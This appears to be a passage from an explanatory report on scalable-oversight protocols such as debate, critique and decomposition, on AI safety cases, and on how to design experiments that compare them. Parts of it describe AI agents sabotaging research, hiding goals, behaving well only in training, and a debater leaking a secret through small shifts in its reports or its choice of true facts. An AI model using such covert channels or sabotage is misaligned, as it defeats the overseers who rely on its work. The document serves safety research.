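To keep the error rate low after deployment, the developer continues to train the agent on debates about its answers and actions. This removes much of the difference between training and use, so an agent that behaved well only in training would soon earn lower rewards. For each paper, the developer also trains a version of the model to assess it, runs several debates about it, and uses it only if it passes every debate. If the debates all miss the same errors, repeating them adds little protection.

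The final claim depends on the setting being low-stakes, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only limited harm. Let *L* be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions between rounds of training, and *T* the total number of decisions. Buhl and colleagues give a bound on how much worse the agent does than an aligned one. Leaving out constant factors, the bound is

*L* × *k* × √*T* + *L* × ε′ × *T*

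The first term covers mistakes that the agent makes before training corrects them. The second covers mistakes that remain at equilibrium, which more frequent training does not reduce. If the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, the first term grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold, so over a long deployment the equilibrium error rate matters more than the speed of correction.

The developer also estimates how many bad actions an agent would need to sabotage a research project, and argues that the agent can't take that many before the reset. The sketch cautiously treats every error as if a hostile agent had chosen it to do the most harm. Suppose each run involves 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage requires 50 bad actions. The average run then contains only ten bad actions, but over 100 runs an agent could have the same error rate by taking 1,000 bad actions in one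 run and none in the other 99. The developer therefore needs evidence about the worst run as well as the average.

The table shows how much of the case debate would supply.

| Claim | What debate contributes | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached equilibrium | A clear objective to train against, and a proof that efficient debaters exist | Evidence that models tried the best strategies and that ordinary training can find the equilibrium |
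| Answers at equilibrium are mostly correct | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as *M* | Reliable human judgement, and questions with stable arguments |
| The error rate stays low in use | A reward for each new answer and action | Frequent, correctly configured retraining |
| The remaining errors are tolerable | Repeated debates about each finished paper | An isolated data centre, regular resets, and analysis of how sabotage could happen |

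Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". It also does not cover high-stakes uses, where one mistake could be disastrous and retraining would come too late. They hope to extend it by using debate to check candidate actions before the agent acts, but they are far from confident that this would work.

### Meeting a standard

A safety case needs a protocol to meet a stated standard, and a ranking doesn't show whether it does. In the 2026 experiments on programming and puzzles, for example, debate more than halved Gemini 3 Flash's wrong acceptances, to 8.3% of cases. If the ministry could tolerate at most 1%, debate would fail despite being the better protocol. If two protocols had rates of 0.5% and 0.8%, both would pass, and the ministry could reasonably choose the cheaper one.

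Another limitation is that those experiments measured how often a judge erred about the answers of models that had not trained on its verdicts, while ε is the error rate of the trained agent. A developer would have to measure the trained system or prove something about it before citing a comparison with consultancy as evidence for this part of the case.

A lower-ranked protocol may still be useful if it covers a gap that the best one leaves. Prover-estimator debate protects against flaws that neither side can find, but it doesn't punish a debater who changes the meaning of a word between subclaims. Cross-examination, the rule that let human debaters question a stand-in for their opponent, does punish this. A developer who kept only the higher-ranked of the two would leave one of these problems unsolved. Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol can combine elements of both, but they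 haven't proved that it would keep both protections.

The developer could also add evidence unrelated to debate, such as tests that tempt the model to misbehave or studies of its internal workings. Buhl and colleagues think independent arguments might add up to a decent safety case even if each has flaws. This works only if the arguments really are independent, a problem Buhl, Pfau and Irving later took up with Aleksandr Bowkis.

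### When the evidence shares a flaw

In May 2026, the four researchers published *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next is safe. This research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. A safety case is one form of this assessment. The researchers argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if every agent doing the research is trying to help.

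Experts may disagree about how far the results of an experiment on a model deliberately trained to misbehave apply to the next agent, and a mistake in that judgment would affect every safety case that cites the experiment. Training on human approval makes things worse because it removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model.

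Combining the answers is also difficult. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that the next agent is safe, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that the agent is unsafe. If they all rely on the same theory of how agents behave and add nothing to one another, the odds may be only 2 to 1, which leaves about a 33% chance. The assessment can therefore be wrong even if no individual paper contains a mistake.

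*Automated alignment is harder than you think* traces these shared uncertainties to agents with common weights and training data, human reviewers with common biases, and research methods with common assumptions. A group of papers can share uncertainties even if no two of the papers appear related. According to the paper, current protocols have no satisfactory way to handle this. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, but an overall assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways.

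This also calls into question the low-stakes assumption in the 2025 sketch. Buhl and colleagues suggested that an isolated agent could do essential alignment research because no single run could cause a catastrophe. But an error in research used to approve a more powerful system may cause serious harm after the data centre has been reset. Scientists have often corrected their mistakes by testing a theory and revising it, but an overoptimistic safety assessment might lead people to release a dangerous system before they discover the error.

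The researchers still think decomposition can help, and they suggest ways to test when it does. Non-experts could use different protocols on questions that experts can already answer, or agents could try to reproduce research finished after their training data ends. One team could also hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them with AI help.

Safety-case researchers have already proposed combining evidence with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record how the probability of one claim depends on others. Another idea is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then score these by how well another agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. Reviewers would have fewer dependencies to examine, but they would have to trust that the condensed version left out nothing important.

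### Correct verdicts and unwanted disclosures

A debate could also reach the right verdict and still have unwanted effects. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has several honest ways to win and can choose among them to pursue a hidden aim. In their example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe could select true evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked about the cause.

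They study this mathematically in a version of doubly-efficient debate in which the debater reports, at each step of a long computation, the probability that the next bit is a 1. If the opponent challenges a report, the judge compares it with samples of human judgement. Those samples are noisy, so the judge has to tolerate small differences, which lets a debater shift every report slightly up or down depending on the secret it wants to reveal.

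Let Δ be the size of the shift and *T* the number of steps. Holland and colleagues prove that a small enough Δ barely affects the debater's chance of winning, while the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ² × *T* until the whole secret has been revealed. In the least sensitive computations their theorem covers, the debater can safely shift each report by up to about 0.04 percentage points. Ignoring constant factors, revealing a one-bit secret at that size would take nearly six million steps, so this particular channel is slow.

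A simpler example in the same paper shows a much faster one. A program randomly searches a list for any marked item, and three quarters of the marked items are in one half of the list. The item it returns is always a correct answer, but its position also correctly indicates which half has more marked items three times out of four. A debater choosing which true facts to mention has more freedom than this program, although the theorems don't measure how much a debate in ordinary language would reveal.

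As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a pattern of small shifts in one direction over the last *W* steps. In their analysis, a debater that makes no shifts still wins at least 60% of the time when its claim is true, while one whose shifts are large enough for the new check to detect wins less than 1% of the time. A larger *W* makes the check more sensitive but gives the judge more work. To detect the shifts that the original protocol allowed, *W* would have to be at least 256.

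The remedy addresses only this strategy and does not make transcripts confidential. A debater that alternated upward and downward shifts would average close to zero, but someone who knew the pattern could still read the message. The 2025 sketch's final claim depends on separate runs being unable to coordinate, yet a finished paper that passed every debate might still carry information from one run to the next. Buhl and colleagues had already warned that papers could contain true but misleading statements, and proposed resets and checks for suspicious correlations between outputs.

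### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. The company wants developers to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents.

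*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring, and that the guidelines do not extend to deployment. The fullest description of the review process is in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Another team member must look for flaws in the safety case, assess the risk separately and write a dissent report, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.

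The dissent report resembles critique followed by one rebuttal, but a person writes it and its subject is the safety case. The vetoes are redundant checks, since one reviewer's objection is enough. Neither 卜 nor The Indian Express mentions debate between models, or a protocol that splits hard questions into easier ones for a judge. AI agents do help with some of the checking by looking for faulty training environments that would let a model earn rewards by cheating.

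In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure the guidelines would be enough, but thought fully implementing them would greatly improve on current practice. OpenAI had introduced safety cases as a process by 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It wrote that at each stage it evaluates whether its protections, taken together, are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. A safety case has to answer that question, but the company's reviewers still have to decide what counts as sufficient.

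InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI had proposed a similar test for the whole industry. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. For the first level, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor how the models work. A debate protocol that outperformed every alternative would help a company pass only if it also made the models easier to monitor.

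In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Debate would bear most directly on the claim about training, because a judge who can't tell good work from bad may unknowingly reward subversion. The other three claims would still need evidence from tests, records of use and monitoring.

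## Which experiments answer which question

Different decisions about oversight call for different experiments. A health ministry with no oversight procedure has to choose a first method. If it already uses a critic, it may be deciding whether to add debates, and if it runs three methods, it may want to drop the least useful. A method that comes first in an experiment designed for one of these decisions can come last in an experiment designed for another.

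### Matching the design to the decision

| Decision | Experiment | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one method under a fixed budget | Head-to-head: run each method alone | Total cost, including the judge's time |
| Add a method to an existing system | Run the system with and without the new part | Everything already in the system |
| Simplify a system | Ablation: remove a part and measure the loss | The remaining parts |
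| Learn whether parts help each other | Factorial design: test every combination | The questions, the answers under review and the judge |
| Choose an order of stages | Order swap: run the same stages in each order | The stages and their total cost |

Factorial designs are common in medicine. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that tested aspirin and an omega-3 fatty acid against bowel polyps. Patients received one of the two, both, or two placebos. Each treatment and its placebo make up a factor, and the treatments interact if the effect of one depends on whether patients also receive the other. A full factorial design for critique, decomposition and debate, each either present or absent, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arms.

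### An invented example

Suppose the ministry runs all eight arms on old reports that a statistician has already checked. All the figures in this example are invented. The last column gives the extra time the civil servant spends on each report.

| Methods | Judge accuracy | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | – |
| Critique | 70% | 10 minutes |
| Decomposition | 66% | 20 minutes |
| Debate | 72% | 50 minutes |
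| Critique and decomposition | 82% | 30 minutes |
| Critique and debate | 73% | 60 minutes |
| Decomposition and debate | 75% | 70 minutes |
| All three | 83% | 80 minutes |

Debate is the best single method, scoring 72%, but the best pair is critique and decomposition, which scores 82%. If the ministry had chosen debate first and then added the method that works best with it, it would have added decomposition and reached only 75%.

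The single-method scores also don't account for how long each method takes. A critique takes less time than a debate, and the civil servant could use the time saved to add a decomposition. Comparing single methods over equal time therefore becomes a test of which pair works best.

To calculate the interaction between two methods, add the pair's score to the unaided score and subtract the two single scores:

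- **Critique and decomposition:** 82 + 60 − 70 − 66 = +6
- **Critique and debate:** 73 + 60 − 70 − 72 = −9
- **Decomposition and debate:** 75 + 60 − 66 − 72 = −3

Critique alone adds 10 points and decomposition alone adds 6, so the pair would score 76% if their gains simply added up. The pair scores 82%, perhaps because decomposition identifies the three tables that matter and the critic then reads them more closely. The gains from critique and debate overlap instead, as expected, since a debate usually opens with a critique.

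Because of these interactions, there is no single answer to how much each method contributes.

| Method | Points gained when used alone | Average gain across all settings | Points lost when removed from the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | 10 | 8.75 | 8 |
| Decomposition | 6 | 7.75 | 10 |
| Debate | 12 | 6.25 | 1 |

Debate ranks first in one column and last in the other two. Kahan and colleagues ask researchers to state whether they want a treatment's effect with or without the other treatment, and comparisons of oversight methods should state this too. For a ministry with no oversight, the relevant figure is the gain from debate alone. A ministry that already uses critique and decomposition can use the last column, which shows that removing debate from the full system loses one point, the same amount that adding debate to the other two methods gains.

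Removing parts one at a time can also mislead a developer who plans to drop several. The losses from removing critique and debate separately add up to 9 points, but removing both lowers accuracy from 83% to 66%, a loss of 17 points. When the ministry removes only one of them, the other makes up for part of the loss.

### Whether one more point is worth buying

Adding debate to critique and decomposition produces one more correct verdict per 100 reports. Each debate takes the civil servant 50 minutes, so she spends about 83 hours on debates for that one verdict. Critique and decomposition together take her 50 hours and produce 22 more correct verdicts than she would reach unaided, which is a little over two hours per additional verdict. On these figures, the ministry should leave debate out unless one more correct verdict is worth two weeks of her time.

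Debate might be worth keeping if it mostly stops dangerous reports that would otherwise get through. The ministry can't tell this from the accuracy figures, because a net gain of one correct verdict could mean that debate corrected five verdicts and spoiled four. It should read the reports on which the verdict changed. If debate catches several flawed reports and its only new mistakes are rejecting sound ones, it may be worth keeping for reports on which patients' lives depend.

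The ministry would also struggle to show that the one-point difference was real. With different reports in each arm, it would need about 22,700 verdicts per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 82% and 83%. Giving both arms the same reports would reduce that number, but probably not enough. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* kept the proposer's answers fixed and compared verdicts problem by problem. Even so, for the two pairs of models in which debate had no clear benefit, tests on up to 976 programming problems could reliably detect only gains of at least about 3 to 5 points.

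### The case against testing every combination

Eight arms take more work than three, and interactions are much harder to measure than the effect of a single method. The ministry needs about 240 verdicts in each of two arms, or 480 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting debate's 12-point gain over the unaided judge. It needs about 820 in each of four arms, or about 3,300 in total, for the same chance of detecting the 9-point overlap between critique and debate. At an hour per verdict, the larger experiment would take one person nearly two years of full-time work.

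An interaction is a difference between two differences, so chance errors in four scores affect it. Andrew Gelman shows in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) that, with equal numbers in every arm, an interaction estimate has twice the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of a main effect estimate. A main effect is a treatment's average effect across the arms. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so estimating the interaction with the same precision takes four times the data. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, detecting it takes sixteen times the data.

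In his original 2018 post, Gelman considered a study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect. The same study would have only about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large as the main effect. An estimate of the interaction would have to be at least 2.8 times its true size to reach statistical significance, so the few studies that did detect it would greatly exaggerate it.

A factorial design is an efficient way to estimate each method's average gain if the methods don't interact, but oversight methods probably do. Every verdict contributes to the estimates for all three methods, since half of the arms include each method and half don't. This is why the weight-loss trial *Optimizing Self-Monitoring in a Digital Weight Loss Intervention (Spark)* could be designed to test three parts of a programme with 176 participants, 22 in each of eight groups. In the ministry's case,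 200 verdicts per arm would give a margin of error of about 4 points on each method's average gain, enough to show that all three help on average. The margin on each interaction would be nearly 9 points, too wide to establish any of them.

Those average gains aren't enough for the ministry because the methods interact. Debate adds 12 points alone but only 1 point to the best pair, and its average gain of 6.25 points describes neither case. Kahan and colleagues say that one trial generally cannot be designed both to test several treatments efficiently and to measure how they interact. They also report that many trials meant to study interactions were too small to do so.

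Researchers sometimes avoid the larger sample by wrongly inferring an interaction from two separate significance tests. Suppose debate significantly improves an unaided judge but has no significant effect once the judge has a critique. This doesn't show that critique makes debate redundant, because chance alone can make one result significant and the other not. The statistics blog Data Colada lists this mistake as a common reason why small studies appear to find interactions. The ministry would have to test directly whether debate's gain differs between the unaided judge and the judge with a critique.

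Testing more methods together adds to the difficulty. Three methods have four possible interactions, three between pairs and one among all three. If none of these existed and the ministry tested for each at the usual 5% level, it would still have about a 19% chance of wrongly detecting at least one. Testing every combination of six methods would require 64 arms.

The ministry may not need to measure the interactions. If it only wants the best system for its money, it can directly compare the combinations within its budget. About 270 verdicts per arm would be enough to distinguish the best pair's 82% from debate's 72%. It should then test the winner again on new reports, because the highest of several scores probably benefited from luck. Precise estimates of the interactions matter more to researchers who want to explain why a combination works or predict how it will do with another judge.

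### Running only some of the arms

Engineers often reduce the number of runs with a fractional factorial design, which tests only a chosen subset of the combinations. *Fractional factorial designs*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that engineers usually run a half or a quarter of the combinations, chosen to keep the design balanced. In an example from Rocke (2025), *Fractional Factorial Designs*, researchers studied five floor wax ingredients with 8 runs instead of 32.

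The ministry could split its eight arms into two balanced halves, one with the three single methods and the full system, and the other with the unaided judge and the three pairs. Each half gives an estimate of every method's average gain from only four arms, but in this example the two sets of estimates are very different.

| Method | Average gain from all eight arms | From the single methods and full system | From the unaided judge and pairs |
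|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | 8.75 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Decomposition | 7.75 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Debate | 6.25 | 9.5 | 3 |

Debate looks best in the half with the single methods because critique and decomposition are combined only in the full system, which also includes debate. Debate's estimated effect therefore includes some of the benefit of combining the other two. In the half with the pairs, critique and decomposition are combined only in an arm without debate, so debate looks worse than it is. Collecting more verdicts in the same four arms would not correct either error.

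A fractional design works better with more factors. Suppose the ministry also wants to know whether the civil servant should record her own verdict before seeing any help. A full design would need 16 arms, but a half fraction needs eight. According to NIST, a half fraction of four factors mixes each main effect only with three-factor interactions, which are often small. But it mixes two-factor interactions with one another. The ministry could learn which of the four changes help on average, but it could not tell whether an extra gain came from combining critique with decomposition or from combining debate with the early verdict.

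A small full design is better than a fraction of a large one for a question about one pair of methods. Four arms (the unaided judge, critique alone, decomposition alone, and the two together) are enough to estimate the +6 interaction when debate is absent. If the ministry is certain to keep its critic, it should include the critic in all four arms and vary only decomposition and debate.

Researchers who use model judges can also save money by reusing transcripts instead of generating new arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested the stronger judge and the simpler prompt on saved transcripts. This gives eight arms, one for each combination of judge, prompt, and presence or absence of a critique, although the paper does not present them as a three-factor design.

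The simpler prompt's effect depended on which judge used it and whether that judge saw a critique. When the judge saw only the answer, the simpler prompt raised the smaller judge's macro-F1 by 8.5 points and lowered the larger judge's by 1.3, a difference of 9.8 points. When the judge also saw a critique, the prompt changed either judge's score by only 0.1 points. A developer who tested the simpler prompt on the smaller judge without a critic would have seen a large improvement that almost disappeared once a critic was added. Repeating a test on the same report is harder with people, because a civil servant who has already reviewed the report can't come to it fresh.

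The ministry can also do fewer runs when the checks are redundant, meaning that the critic, the decomposition and the debate each flag reports without seeing one another's output. It can run each method separately on the same reports, record the flags, and calculate how many flawed reports any combination would catch and how many sound ones it would reject. These three runs give the same information as all eight arms. But the ministry has to run the combination itself when the civil servant reads several outputs together, as in the invented example, or when one method works on another's output.

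### Swapping the order of stages

The invented example treats critique and decomposition as one arm, although the ministry could combine them in either order. If decomposition comes first, the critic reads only the tables the conclusion seems to depend on. If critique comes first, the critic reads all 120 pages, and decomposition then splits the critic's objections into questions the civil servant can check.

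Suppose the pair scores 82% with decomposition first and 76% with critique first. We would expect 76% from the methods' separate gains, so the six-point bonus comes from putting decomposition first. An experiment that tested only one order could not show this. Testing every order in a full factorial design would double the arms from 8 to 16, because each pair has two orders and the full system has six. Finding a promising combination first and then swapping its stages requires fewer arms.

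A critic uses less computing power on three tables than on a whole report, so the ministry should give both orders the same total computing power, for example by running more critiques when decomposition comes first. It should also give the two versions of a report to different judges, or the second result will partly reflect what the judge remembers from the first. It should check separately how each order deals with errors outside the three tables, which the critic never sees if decomposition comes first.

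### Finding the part that failed

When a combined system accepts a flawed report, its final verdict doesn't show which part was responsible, but researchers can trace the failure if they know where the error in the report is. Recchia and colleagues built *FindTheFlaws* for such studies. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban. In one dataset, reviewers examined 4,843 sentences individually and agreed that 1,896 were flawed.

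For critique, researchers can check whether the critic named the marked error or objected to something else. For decomposition, they can check whether any subquestion covered the error and whether the model answered that subquestion correctly. In a debate, they can see whether either side pointed out the error and whether the judge relied on that point.

Suppose the ministry tests decomposition on 100 flawed reports with marked errors. The subquestions cover the error in 80 reports, the model answers the relevant subquestion correctly in 72, and the civil servant rejects 45 because of what she learned. Better subquestions could help with at most 20 reports, and better answers with another 8. The largest loss is the 27 reports where she has the right answer but doesn't act on it. If she also rejected 25 reports for mistaken reasons, an ordinary test would count all 70 rejections as errors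 caught through decomposition.

*FindTheFlaws* shows that this distinction matters for current models. Recchia and colleagues asked models whether a solution was flawed and compared the error each model named with the one experts had marked. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but much worse at identifying the error. A developer who chose a critic by its verdicts alone might think the three models were interchangeable.

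Even an argument for the right verdict can be unreliable. Expert programmers found problems in 323 of 648 model-written arguments that correctly stated whether a program worked. In a debate, a model might win with such an argument while giving the judge a false reason.

Marked errors can also help explain why debate does worse on harder questions. The judge may find good arguments harder to follow, or the debaters may rely more on false ones, and accuracy falls in both cases. If debaters still point to the real error, the ministry should work on the judge's instructions or training. If they increasingly invent errors, debate is rewarding the wrong behaviour, and improving the judge may not be enough.

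These measurements also have errors. A Claude model decided whether each named error matched the expert's description. When an argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, experts matched the reference description only 26% of the time. Models wrote many of the flaws on request, and experts then revised them. Recchia and colleagues warn that a model trained to win debates, or one trying to deceive, might make different errors.

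### Baselines from another family

All eight arms of the ministry's experiment test ways to improve the judge's verdicts. A developer could instead try to learn more from imperfect verdicts, which is the aim of weak-to-strong generalization. Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) argues that researchers should treat the two approaches as a single line of research, mix them freely, and compare a technique from one approach with a baseline from the other or with a hybrid.

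He gives two examples of hybrids. In one, a model critiques two answers, a person picks the better one and states their confidence, and the developer trains a reward model only on the confident choices. In the other, a person splits a task among copies of a weaker model, and a stronger model learns from the combined answers. The developer adds noise to those answers, hoping the stronger model will learn something more robust than an imitation of its supervisors.

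This proposal could change the ministry's decision. The ministry might find that debate improves the civil servant's verdicts by three points, but that training only on the verdicts she was sure of produces an equally good model at almost no cost. An experiment that compared only oversight protocols would not include that option. A small factorial design can test both approaches, with one factor for improving the verdicts and another for improving how the model learns from them. The 2025 experiment by Lang and colleagues came close to this design but lacked a necessary arm with four weak models and no debates.

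Radhakrishnan also recommends testing protocols under two assumptions. If models aren't trying to defeat oversight, researchers can test which protocol performs best on questions with known answers. If the most capable models may be deceptive, researchers have to test whether a protocol still works when those models try to undermine it. He would choose a protocol by giving each result the weight its situation deserves.

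An interaction measured with cooperative models might not hold for deceptive ones. Critique and decomposition could reinforce each other when the model tries to find the error, but both could fail when the same model tries to hide it. The ministry should repeat at least the most promising arms under the assumption that the model is deceptive before relying on the +6 interaction.

### Accuracy before and after training

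All the accuracy figures in the invented example are test-time results, meaning that the models stay fixed while the judge reviews their work. These figures are enough if the ministry only wants to decide which reports to accept. A developer who will use the verdicts as rewards also needs to know what a model learns from them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that better labels don't guarantee a better or more robust model.

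To measure the effect of training, the developer would train identical copies of a model, each on verdicts from a different protocol, and test them on new questions with known answers. Every copy should receive the same amount of training. The developer should then measure the judge's accuracy again, because a model may have learned which of its errors the judge accepts. A protocol that scored 82% at the start could score much lower on work by a model trained to satisfy it.

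The rankings before and after training could differ, because scattered errors tend to average out in training, whereas systematic ones do not. Suppose critique with decomposition gives 82% accurate verdicts but almost always accepts one kind of statistical mistake, while decomposition with debate gives 75% accurate verdicts with scattered errors. The first pair is better for reviewing today's reports, but the second might train the better model. The agent score difference can give an early warning, but it is measured before the models have learned from their rewards.

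Testing every combination is even more expensive when the outcome is a trained model. Ten thousand test questions can measure one trained model very precisely, but they provide little information about how much the result would vary if the developer repeated the training. Each training run counts as only one observation of that variation. Five runs in each of eight arms would mean training 40 models, and the interaction estimates would still be less precise than the main-effect estimates.

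A developer with limited resources could use test-time experiments to narrow the choice to two or three protocols, then repeat the training only for those. This risks discarding a part of a protocol that helps only in training. For example, rebuttals barely changed verdicts in the 2026 experiments, but they might teach a critic not to invent flaws. If the developer has a specific reason to expect such an effect, it should include that protocol in the training comparison even if the test-time score is unimpressive.
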